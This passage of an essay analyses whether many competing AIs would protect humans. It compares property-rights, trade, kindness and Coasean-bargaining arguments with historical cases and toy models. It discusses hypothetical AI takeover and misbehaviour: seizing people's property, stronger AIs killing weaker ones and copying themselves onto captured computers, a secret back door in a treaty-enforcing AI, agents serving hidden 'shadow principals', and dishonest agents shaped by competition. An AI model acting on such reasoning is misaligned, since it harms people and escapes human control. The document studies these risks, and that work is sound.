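To support the first step, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, who between 1918 and 1921 nationalised industry without compensation, took peasants' crops and suppressed private trade. In a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A world war and a civil war contributed a good deal to that collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner in the country, whereas AIs that robbed only people would threaten a much narrower group of owners.

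Assadi's Alaskan example comes closer. He estimates that property in Alaska, excluding federal land, is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win a war if the Alaskans resisted. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because everyone would wonder who was next.

His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that he could easily be in an Alaskan's position himself, and that Alaskans do useful work and would fight back. In the economy Assadi imagines, people may do nothing useful. AIs could then take property only from owners who contribute nothing. Assadi answers that an AI that is useful today will one day be obsolete and want to live off its savings, so it would not want a rule that takes everything from useless owners.

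AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, but Assadi suggests that people might get upgrades too. He adds that even AIs with no fear of obsolescence might leave people alone to avoid a strike by weaker AIs. But as Filan points out, the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors have never had.

Each American would also gain only about $3,000 from robbing Alaska. Humans living among AIs would be a much more tempting target at first, because they would own nearly everything.

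Suppose ten equally rich AIs and all the world's people together own 100 units of property. The AIs could seize what people own and share it equally, which would leave each AI with 10 units. But each would then risk losing everything in a later seizure.

| People's share of all property | Each AI's property if it leaves people alone | Each AI's property after a seizure | Risk of being next that would deter an AI |
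|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10 | over 90% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | over 50% |
| 10% | 9 | 10 | over 10% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | over 1% |

Suppose each AI tries to maximise the property it can expect to have, and would lose none in fighting. The risk of having its own property seized next would then deter it from seizing people's property only if that risk were greater than people's share of all property. Likewise, if a seizure damaged the economy enough to make everything worth 20 per cent less, the damage would deter the AIs only while people owned less than 20 per cent of all property.

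The convention would therefore protect people least at the beginning, when they own almost everything and are safe mainly because AIs are too weak to take it. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most of the world's property over time by earning higher wages. If that happens before they can overpower people, their fear of having their own property taken next could become a strong protection. But if AIs can overpower people while people still own most things, that fear would have to be enormous to stop them.

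### The conditions and the hard cases

Assadi says his argument would fail if a single AI could do everything by itself, because it would have nobody to coordinate with and no use for the convention. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to a sudden, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software that might produce such an AI. He thinks this is unlikely because past progress has relied on more chips and data, and the improvement would be too fast for anyone to add much of either.

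AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property rights. Assadi doubts that they could, because even rational bargainers hide information from one another and cannot always commit to future actions. For instance, two AIs might build a third to enforce a treaty, but one of the two could secretly give it a back door.

His argument also requires AIs to join human economies gradually, while they still depend on people for some tasks. They would then acquire property under human law and have something to lose by abandoning that law later. He argues that the weaker party in a shared legal system does not have to be as sophisticated as the stronger one. A man who sells ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon does not take his stall. The comparison is incomplete because Amazon faces police and courts that it does not control, while the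 only police among AIs might be other AIs.

Assadi considers the colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case of a stronger group gaining by taking everything from a weaker one. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and by his account its small population gradually lost much of its technology. British settlers arrived in 1803 and killed many Tasmanians in a brief war, and the colonial government exiled most of the survivors to a smaller island. Assadi says negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He concludes that people would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encountered them.

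The Tasmanians did negotiate with the colonial government, but they could not make it honour the deal. From 1830 the governor's envoy, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the remaining groups and persuaded most of them to leave. In 1846 some of the exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it. About 200 people had gone to the settlement there, and only 47 were left when it closed in 1847. Aboriginal Tasmanians live on today, many of them descended from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

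The Cherokee are arguably a harder case for Assadi, because they had gone a long way towards joining the American system. They had treaties with the United States, farmed settled land and had adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. Georgia still gave away their land by lottery in 1832, and in 1838 federal troops began driving most of them west. Assadi argues that this policy was not clearly rational, because it taught other tribes to distrust American offers and made later wars worse. That may be true, but the settlers who won land in the lottery had little reason to fear that they would be next, because they knew which owners the policy was aimed at.

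### Trade as a reason for peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, along with rights to make contracts and sue, but mainly so that people and AIs can trade. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) begins with the present law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If the AI's goals differ from the developer's, the developer has a strong incentive to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has a strong incentive to resist.

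They model this as a game between people and AIs. Each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each cell of the table, the first number is people's payoff and the second is the AIs'.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People ignore AIs** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

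If the AIs attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore people, people get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. The result depends on the order of the payoffs and not on the exact numbers.

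Salib and Goldstein reject some simpler remedies. Threats of punishment would do little to deter AIs that already expect to be shut down. A right not to be shut down would hurt people roughly as much as it helped the AIs, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. A treaty not to fight would be unenforceable, since no court would be left after one side had destroyed the other.

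Courts can, however, enforce small deals. In Salib and Goldstein's second game, a buyer and a seller get 3 each from an honest exchange and 1 each if neither keeps the bargain. Without a court, a player who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so both are tempted to cheat. If a court makes the cheater pay the price plus some costs, each gets 2, so both do better by being honest. An AI might make a similar deal to develop a vaccine in return for computing time. Each deal benefits both sides, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the value of many years of deals would soon exceed what either side could gain by attacking.

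For example, suppose peace also brings each side trade worth 100 a year. Over 40 years, peace is worth 7,000 to the AIs, while attacking people who leave them alone is worth 5,000. But if the AIs expect people to have nothing to sell after 15 years, peace is worth only 4,500, and attacking is better for them. Even with 40 years of trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, so peace depends on each side believing that the other wants it.

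Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to moderately powerful AIs, which could hurt people badly but would run a real risk in a war. They argue that such AIs may want human labour for longer than many people expect, because of *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI does every job better than a person, its time may be too valuable to spend on some of them.

As Assadi notes, Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's own argument would still apply if nobody wanted to hire people and they lived entirely off what they owned, but it depends on there being many AIs that worry about one another. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. Trade with people could be just as valuable to one AI as to many, so their argument is not really about the safety of a multipolar world.

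Assadi also expects property rights to encourage alignment, because a company would lose money on an AI that kept all its wages. Filan objects that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it do whatever else people wanted, in which case property rights would matter much less. Assadi replies that later generations of AIs may drift from the values of the first, and that people will then need the protection of property rights.

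### Where AIs would draw the line

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the property argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not convinced that there will be many AIs of similar ability, but they think people would be in danger even if there were. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that people own most of the Earth. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that he is a thief, and an AI might likewise rob people without alarming other AIs. People did not respect the property of the dodo, and human law protects animals only as far as people want it to.

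AIs may also be able to trust one another in ways that exclude people. They could build a joint successor, which people could not vet. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could also inspect each other's minds or redesign themselves to be easier to check.

To show why legal ownership alone might not last, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice own most of the property and make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The law requires the human residents to obey. Nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would end, but we would expect the humans to gain nearly all the power.

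These comparisons with animals are weaker than they look. Assadi borrows a point from Katja Grace, that people do not trade with ants mainly because ants cannot understand an offer. People could understand an AI's offer. Filan counters that people understand pigs' simple interest in not being killed and kill them anyway. Assadi responds that animals do not themselves respect any rule against killing. He adds that most people have never considered that their treatment of animals might influence how AIs treat people, while AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming.

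The English monasteries are a better test, because monks understood property law and their houses had held land under it for centuries. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII's government closed the monasteries and took their land, and the Crown later sold much of it to nobles and gentry. English landowners still supported property rights afterwards, and those who bought monastic land had every reason to insist that the confiscations stop there. Most of the monks survived, many on royal pensions, but the property system had continued after a whole class of owners was removed.

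Assadi's argument works only if AIs can't agree on a rule that protects only AIs' property, or doubt that such a rule would keep protecting all of them. That is plausible if AIs vary widely in ability, if people and AIs own firms together, and if older models expect newer ones to treat them as they treated people. Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including some in his own congregation. Niemöller learned that persecution spreads, but too late to help its first victims.

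Critics have to show that AIs would see a clear division between themselves and people, and would expect their own property to stay safe if they took people's. The division looks easy to show, since few groups of owners are as easy to tell apart as people and computer programs. The expectation of safety is harder to show, because an AI that promises to respect its allies today may be much stronger, or have different goals, in a few years. If people own 10 per cent of everything, as in the earlier example, the critics need AIs to put the risk of losing their own property next below 10 per cent, and the defenders need them to put it higher. Nobody has good evidence about how high AIs would put that risk, but the cases of the Cherokee and the monasteries suggest that owners can feel quite safe when they rob a group they do not belong to.

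Assadi puts the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks a major part of the risk that would remain with property rights is that one AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else.

### What property can buy

Even if no AI ever stole anything, people could die because they could not afford what they need to survive. The standard theorems about competitive markets assume that everyone could survive without trading. In *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1995), the economists Jeffrey Coles and Peter Hammond drop that assumption and show that a market can be in equilibrium, with supply equal to demand for every good, while some people starve. The outcome can even be Pareto-optimal, because feeding the starving would leave someone else with less.

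Their main example is an economy of farmers who need fixed amounts of land and labour to grow each unit of food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 farmers. Each needs one ration to survive and can work up to four plots, and each plot yields one ration. Sixty farmers own three plots each and the other 40 own none. The owners can work all their land themselves with time to spare, so nobody will pay for labour and the wage is zero. The land produces 180 rations, which is enough for everyone. But the 40 landless farmers cannot buy any, so they starve even though nobody has broken a contract or taken anyone's property.

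Coles and Hammond show that dividing the land equally would save everyone in an economy like this. So would taxing income from land to pay for an equal grant to each person. In the example, a tax of about 56 per cent would buy everyone one ration and leave each owner with 2.33. Subsidising food would not help, because the landless have no income to buy it with, even at a lower price. In Coles and Hammond's model, food subsidies never save anyone, though this result depends on the assumption that land and labour combine in fixed proportions.

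If machines did all the work, people without property would be in the position of landless farmers. Comparative advantage may ensure that some job is worth giving to a person, but it does not ensure that the job pays enough to buy food.

Owning property helps, but how much it helps depends on what people own. Suppose a retired woman has an income of 100 a year from bonds and spends 40 on food, housing and heating. AIs want land and energy for their own projects and bid up the prices, so these necessities cost 10 per cent more each year while her income grows by 3 per cent. After 14 years they cost more than her whole income. If she owned a farm with its own power supply, the same rise in prices would make her richer without raising her living costs.

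Hanson expects the economy to become so large that people's savings will buy a lot. If people kept 1 per cent of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, they would have ten times as much as everyone has now. That would buy plenty of anything AIs could produce in greater quantities. But AIs cannot make more of the Earth's surface, and they could bid for it with the other 99 per cent. People who still owned their land could refuse to sell, but the rest would need something like Coles and Hammond's tax and grant, which would require a government with the power to tax AIs and a reason to keep people alive.

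## What changes if some agents care about people

A government would need a reason to tax AIs to keep people alive. Indifferent AIs would not give it one, but a single agent that cares about people and has some power could. Cancellation fails because averaging indifferent goals cannot produce concern for people, but this objection does not defeat coverage, the claim that some of many agents will care.

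### The chance that at least one agent cares

If each of n agents independently has a chance p of caring about people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the same formula used earlier for the chance that at least one agent is harmful, with p redefined.

| Chance that any one agent cares | 1 agent | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 88% | almost 100% |
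| 1% | 1% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Adding agents greatly raises the chance that at least one cares about people if developers succeed in making such an agent one time in ten, but barely raises it if they succeed one time in a million. At the lower rate, it would take about 690,000 agents to reach an even chance.

The top row also depends on the agents being independent of one another. Suppose all the world's agents come from four training methods, and each method has a 10 per cent chance of producing only agents that care and otherwise produces none. The chance that any agent cares is then 34 per cent, whether there are 20 agents or 20 million. With only one method it is 10 per cent.

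If each agent has a 10 per cent chance of caring about people, caring agents will hold 10 per cent of the power on average, however many agents there are. But the number of agents affects how much that share is likely to vary. Suppose there are 20 independent agents with equal power. If people need only one caring agent with a twentieth of the world's power, having 20 agents instead of one raises the chance of meeting that need from 10 per cent to 88 per cent. If they need caring agents to hold more than half the power, it lowers the chance from 10 per cent to less than one in a million. So the higher chance that at least one agent cares is a good argument for many AIs only if people can get by when caring agents hold a small share of the power.

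On the *If Anyone Builds It* page about many AIs, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that if one AI in ten were good, people might get a tenth of the universe. They doubt whether developers can reach one in ten.

Another companion page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not be enough to get an AI's values almost right. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might give people the same "best" day forever. They do not expect that outcome, because engineers who could get that close could probably get the last value right too. They think an AI is more likely to pick up a few drives that look human, such as something like curiosity or a taste for conservation. It might then preserve people in an edited form, much as a conservationist with enough power might edit parasites out of nature.

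They believe the world is in the bottom row of the table or below it. Nobody has measured p, and its value depends on what counts as caring. It may well be tiny if caring means wanting people to flourish in the way they would choose for themselves, but it could be much higher if caring only means leaving them alone.

### How much a small concern buys

An agent might also care about people a little, alongside other things. Take the budget from the social media example, in which the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The agents now want A and B, with a weight of 1 on each, and put a small weight w on D, which stands for human welfare. They maximise A + B + wD, and their best plan sets

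D = 10w / √(2 + w²)

If w is 0.01, D is 0.07. If people need D to be at least 2 to survive, w has to be at least about 0.29, so the agents must care nearly a third as much about a unit of human welfare as about a unit of A.

Keeping D at 2 would reduce A plus B from 14.14 to 13.86, a loss of only 2 per cent. Agents with a small w won't accept this loss because they care about units of welfare, not specifically about the point at which people die. An agent that cared about survival as a yes-or-no matter would keep D at 2 if it valued survival at slightly more than 2 per cent of its total score.

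The answer also depends on how the agents value each additional unit and how the attributes are limited. If the sum of the attributes, rather than the sum of their squares, can be at most 100, each unit of D always replaces a unit of A or B. Agents that maximise A + B + wD then leave D at zero for any w below 1, because a unit of A or B adds 1 to their total and a unit of D adds only w.

If the agents have the same budget but maximise log A + log B + w log D, they give D a share w/(2 + w) of the budget, which is about 0.5 per cent if w is 0.01. With logarithms, doubling a quantity from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling it from 40 to 80. The agents never let D reach zero, because log D falls without limit as D approaches zero.

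| Budget and goals | D's share of the budget if w = 0.01 | If w = 0.29 | If w = 0.99 | w that gives D 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to 100, each unit counts equally | 0.005% | 4% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Attributes add up to 100, each unit counts equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Attributes add up to 100, each doubling counts equally | 0.5% | 13% | 33% | 0.08 |

(The 4 per cent in the last column is what D = 2 uses up in the first row. In the second row, no weight gives D exactly that share as the agents' only best plan, because D gets everything once w is above 1.)

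It also matters whether concern for people is concentrated in one agent or spread over all of them. Imagine ten agents with 10 units of resources each. Each unit can provide one unit of help to people or one unit of steel, and an agent values each additional unit of either as much as the last. If one agent cares only about people and the other nine care only about steel, people get 10 units of help, provided the first agent can hold on to its resources. If every agent instead puts a weight of 0.1 on people and 0.9 on steel, each spends everything on steel because it values a unit of steel more, and people get nothing.

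This is an advantage of having separate agents, but they could bargain it away. If the ten agents pooled everything in a joint successor that maximised the weighted sum of their goals, concern for people would again have a weight of 0.1 against 0.9 for steel, and people would get nothing. To prevent this, a caring agent would have to insist on a guaranteed share of the resources, not just a weight in the sum.

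### Whether a trace of kindness would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a tiny amount of kindness in AI agents might save people. He made the case in comments on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* reprints most of the exchange. He uses "kindness" to mean caring about what existing weak agents want, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a big sacrifice. He measures it roughly by the share of resources an agent would spend on helping them.

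Christiano thinks people would together spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting the preferences of existing weak agents. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as about 90 per cent confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He finds that confidence hard to justify because humans are the only smart minds anyone has seen.

His argument is similar to the coverage argument, but applied within a single mind. If an AI's preferences are a messy collection of many parts, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of them to be kind. He adds that acting on so small a concern would use almost none of the AI's resources, so there is little pressure to remove it, although people disagree about whether competition would wear it away.

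Yudkowsky has replied that human kindness came from many accidents, such as the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to understand other people. Christiano answers that if so many things can produce kindness, other minds are likely to have some of them too. Developers also train AIs to imitate people and to appear kind. Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people while they were still not very intelligent, whereas training continues as an AI gets smarter and could remove kindness if it hurt the AI's performance in training.

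Commenters disagree about whether today's language models suggest that some AI agents would care about people. One argues that a model trained on human text starts with roughly the human range of kindness, and that training it to be helpful probably makes it kinder, while training it for other objectives might make it less kind. Another replies that a model can write kindly without having any preference for being kind.

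Whether a trace of kindness is enough depends on how much AIs would have to give up to spare people. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that collected sunlight throughout the solar system could leave the Earth its share by giving up roughly that fraction. Being willing to use a billionth of their resources for people would be enough for this, but a trillionth would not. Christiano suggests a similar boundary. He accepts that at a trillionth people might survive only as stored records of their brains, but at a billionth he doesn't think they have to die at all.

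Keeping people safe would take a far larger share of the AIs' resources early on, because AIs that had not yet left the Earth would get almost everything they used from it. One commenter imagines a race so intense that the AIs' energy use boils the oceans and people can survive only in huge shelters. If an AI was willing to devote a millionth of its resources to people, that might not be enough for the shelters. The commenter is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that happened.

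Christiano also speaks loosely of the resources an agent would spend on weak creatures, the weight it gives their preferences and the fraction of its "subagents" that are kind, as if these went together. But in the second row of the table, an agent with a weight of 0.99 on people spends nothing on them. Christiano's argument works best if an AI's mind is more like a group of agents that each control a budget, or if the AI's goals have diminishing returns.

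Soares accepts that a trillionth of an AI's resources, spent in precisely the right way, would give people a decent chance of an enjoyable future. His main objection is that most ways of caring about weak agents' preferences would go badly. For example, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the people most careful about what they wished for would survive. It is also unclear what satisfying a baby's preferences would involve, or whether the baby would be allowed to grow up.

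Yudkowsky and Soares give more examples. An AI might count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms because they are the most numerous animals. Or it might copy everyone's mind into a simulation and then not intervene, so the first person to master the controls becomes dictator forever.

Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply give it what it wanted. An agent that cares a little about people may still do nothing for them if it would rather use the same resources for something similar that it likes better.

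Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. Most people who try to help someone ask what that person wants, and if the person objects to being killed, they find another way to help. A helper can respect someone's independence without a complete theory of their deepest wishes. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* adds that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species can leave it alone.

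This seems right about keeping people alive, since most people can say clearly that they do not want to die. Soares's objection is stronger over longer periods, when an AI could steer people, one accepted change at a time, to an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suspects that an AI that cared about people would stop caring about them after reflection. People once cared what the gods wanted, and stopped when they no longer believed in gods. An AI might similarly decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused idea, and extend its kindness to some idealised human-like being instead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, finds it implausible that most humans or aliens would end up wanting to eliminate existing people who wished to live. He also points out that agents may make binding commitments before they finish reflecting.

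A more disturbing objection is that an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of human cruelty. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what those people want. He disputes only the claim that AIs would be indifferent enough to use people for their atoms.

Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an unfriendly AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and he thinks people should try hard to avoid one.

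In a world of many AIs, a kind AI would also have to stop the others from taking what people need. Suppose sparing people takes a billionth of all resources. A single AI in control of everything would need to be willing to give up a billionth of what it has. If only one AI in twenty cares, and it holds a twentieth of the resources, it would need to be willing to give up twenty times that share to compensate the other nineteen. If all twenty care slightly, each can contribute a small part, but each may also wait for the others to contribute.

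### What happened to the horses

Soares has pointed out that horses are no longer economically useful, and that those that remain are there because some people like them. The American figures broadly support him. In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) put the number of horses and mules at almost 26 million in 1920 and less than 3.4 million in 1958. Tractors did the work faster and more cheaply. About 49 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1956 became animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

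USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted 2.4 million horses and ponies on US farms, and the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* puts the national total at 6.65 million horses in 2023. Few of these horses pull ploughs. An earlier study, reported in US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*, found that about 81 per cent of 9.2 million horses were for recreation, showing or racing.

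Separate owners have kept millions of horses alive. It was enough that some people liked horses and had money and land that nobody else took. But many people liked horses in 1920 too, and the number of horses and mules still fell by about 87 per cent in less than four decades. The same percentage fall in today's human population would leave roughly a billion people. Owners also decide which horses to breed and how they live, which is close to Soares's worry about an AI that keeps people in a form it prefers.

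### Agents that work for people

Human interests could be covered even if no agent cared about humanity in general. If developers can make AIs that faithfully serve their users, each person could have an agent that looks after their interests. Everyone who wanted to breathe clean air would have an agent that pursued it on their behalf, so human welfare would enter the aggregate goal through millions of individual users.

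Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes such a world in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict with a private deal if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, people would have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, which usually costs more than the deal is worth. AI agents could make these *transaction costs* very small.

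In one of Krier's examples, a family has a child with asthma, so the family's agent broadcasts a high price for driving a diesel truck down the street. The truck's routing agent compares this price with the cost of a detour, then either pays the family and its neighbours or sends the truck another way. If a neighbour is in labour and needs to reach a hospital, the other agents drop their prices to let her through. The residents' agents would also charge for the noise from the parcel planner's vans, so the planner's score would no longer leave it out.

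The agents of 10,000 residents might also form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for accepting a factory's emissions. To discourage people from holding out for absurd sums, Krier suggests that each resident privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and that software combine the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would receive the same price if the deal went through, so exaggerating would mainly risk losing the deal.

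A deal of this kind protects people even if the factory's agent is indifferent to them, which is much more protection than mutual restraint among indifferent AIs could provide. But prices give more weight to the welfare of people who own more. Suppose the emissions are worth 400,000 a year to the factory, and each of the 10,000 residents would accept them for no less than 50. If the residents have a right to clean air, their price is 500,000, which is more than the emissions are worth, so the factory has to stay clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop. If they can afford only 30 each, they can offer only 300,000, and the pollution goes ahead.

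Krier acknowledges this problem, noting that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute because he needs cash. He calls the choice of who starts with which rights a constitutional one. He would begin with the rights in existing law and let democratic politics change them. For some community decisions, he would give everyone an equal vote instead of letting the outcome depend on money.

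People without agents would be even worse off. If 3,000 of the 10,000 residents have no agent, the other 7,000 ask for only 350,000 to give up their clean air. The factory pays them and pollutes, even though the pollution does 500,000 worth of harm to the residents as a whole, and the 3,000 get nothing. Krier proposes that governments provide basic agents, perhaps through vouchers or computing credits, much as they pay for public defenders.

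A basic agent may not be enough against a better one. Krier remarks that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, but phones do not bargain against each other. A reader commenting on the essay's Cosmos Institute page objects that contracts for everything might favor the rich, who would have better agents, and that AIs may differ in intelligence much more than people do.

The agents also have to be loyal. In a programme thesis for a British research funding agency, Obadia (2026) imagines AI agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and check agreements for people. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn that a user's agent may also reflect the objectives of developers, platforms or advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals". If the same company supplied both the factory's agent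 and the residents' agents, the residents might struggle to tell whom their agents were working for.

Krier expects competition to reward loyal agents, because users will leave bad ones. That works if users can recognise bad advice and switch before it does much harm. It is less reassuring if the agents are much smarter than their users, and it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that nobody knows how to give such an agent the right goal. Users may also not insist on the best agent. According to the economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, they will weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them.

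No payment would make some harms acceptable. Krier says agents could do little about someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen, because that person is not looking for a deal. He would have the state handle violence and catastrophic risks, and it would also have to enforce the agents' contracts. People's safety would then depend on the state still being able to overrule the most powerful AIs and their owners.

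Other harms have no price because nobody knows about them. Companies began selling chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators around 1930. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Until then, a perfectly loyal agent that knew only what its principal knew would have charged nothing for the release of CFCs. More capable agents might discover such dangers sooner, but only if someone asked them to look, or if they cared enough about their principals to look without being asked.

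## How competition changes the agents and what they neglect

Agents that look after people have to use some of their resources to do it, and rivals that don't can put those resources into growth instead. Even if half of all powerful agents cared about people today, those agents' share of power could shrink without anyone attacking them or changing their minds.

Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The other gives up one percentage point of growth to spend on human welfare, so it grows by 9 per cent. After t years, the caring group's share of all resources is

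1.09ᵗ / (1.09ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ)

| Years | Caring group's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 1% |

Faster growth would make the caring group's share fall sooner. If the first group doubled every year and the caring group grew by 90 per cent a year, the caring group's share would fall to 29 per cent in about 18 years.

After 100 years of growing at 9 per cent a year, the caring group has about 5,500 times as much as it started with, and it spends about 5,500 times as much on people. But the outcome of a fight or an auction for land depends on how much each side has, and by then the rivals have about two and a half times as much as the caring group.

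### When caring agents keep their share

The table assumes that the cost of caring rises in proportion to wealth. Suppose instead that each group starts with 100 units and the caring group spends a fixed 1 unit on people every year. It still grows by 9 per cent in the first year, but the cost soon becomes trivial, and the group's share of total wealth levels off at about 47 per cent. Food and housing for a stable population might cost a roughly fixed amount, but the cost of leaving land to people might keep rising as AIs find more profitable uses for it.

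Enforced rules can remove the disadvantage. If both groups have to contribute one percentage point of growth, each grows by 9 per cent and their shares stay equal. But someone has to detect and punish any group that doesn't contribute.

If the caring group starts with 99 per cent of all resources, its share takes about 500 years to fall to half. It could use that time to establish rules that protect people after its lead has gone. However, a world in which one group holds 99 per cent of the power is hardly multipolar.

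If customers prefer a company that treats them well, the extra business may cover the cost of doing so. This protects people only while their spending or their work is valuable to the company.

Finally, caring agents could save now and spend later. If they invest exactly as their rivals do for 100 years, they still have half the resources at the end and can then spend them on people. Christiano calls the idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Saving works well for an agent that wants happy people to exist in the distant future, but it doesn't help people who need food this year.

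### What selection favors

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which people copy their minds onto computers and begin to buy skills, such as arithmetic and language, from specialised programs. Eventually they buy decisions about their own lives too. Those who prefer to do things for themselves are less efficient and lose out over time. The successful minds might have no conscious experience, or might be conscious but do only drudgery.

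Bostrom expects that copying, if not limited, would also push average income down to about subsistence level. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and he thinks digital minds might double their numbers in days. If their numbers doubled every week, a government that guaranteed each one an income would have 1,024 times as many claimants after ten weeks.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes this kind of competition in its account of multipolar outcomes. Alexander's blog post *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) describes the book's picture of billions or trillions of agents, probably digital, competing in these conditions. The post's title comes from Bostrom's image of a society full of technological wonders with nobody to enjoy them, like a Disneyland without children.

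In the 2004 paper, Bostrom argues that past progress is poor evidence against such an outcome, though he does not predict it. He also argues that if evolution does lead that way, only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, could prevent a disaster. In his scenarios, competition among many agents is the danger, whereas OpenAI's founders hoped that having many AIs would keep people safe.

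The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies the argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that those traits affect how widely they spread. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions, since they differ from one another, developers build new models from old ones, and companies copy the models that do best.

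Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines a trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense, so an AI can be selfish without intending harm. For example, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control over them.

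But selection does not always favor selfishness. People bred dogs from wolves partly by keeping the animals that were easiest to live with. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, an AI that harms its users is at a disadvantage if the users notice. Selection is more likely to favor selfishness where people cannot judge the results, or where other AIs and automated companies make the choice.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selection pressure from competitive pressure. Selection changes which traits survive, while competition can exist even if the competitors cannot adapt. Hammond, Chan and colleagues consider training the most obvious selection pressure on today's AI systems, because it adjusts a model towards whatever earns a better score. Developers, customers and regulators also exert selection pressure when they choose which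 models to use, copy or ban. AI systems can change much faster than living things, since developers can rewrite their software and retrain them.

Hammond and colleagues warn that competitive training could produce aggressive, dishonest or spiteful agents, especially if developers score agents relative to one another. Suppose an agent can either earn 5 points while its rival also earns 5, or earn 4 while its rival earns 1. It would choose the first option if scored on its own points, but if scored on its lead, it would give up one point so that its rival gets four fewer.

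Competition can also produce abilities that nobody asked for. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools, and another in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. They suggest that developers train agents in settings that reward cooperation and test them with many different partners.

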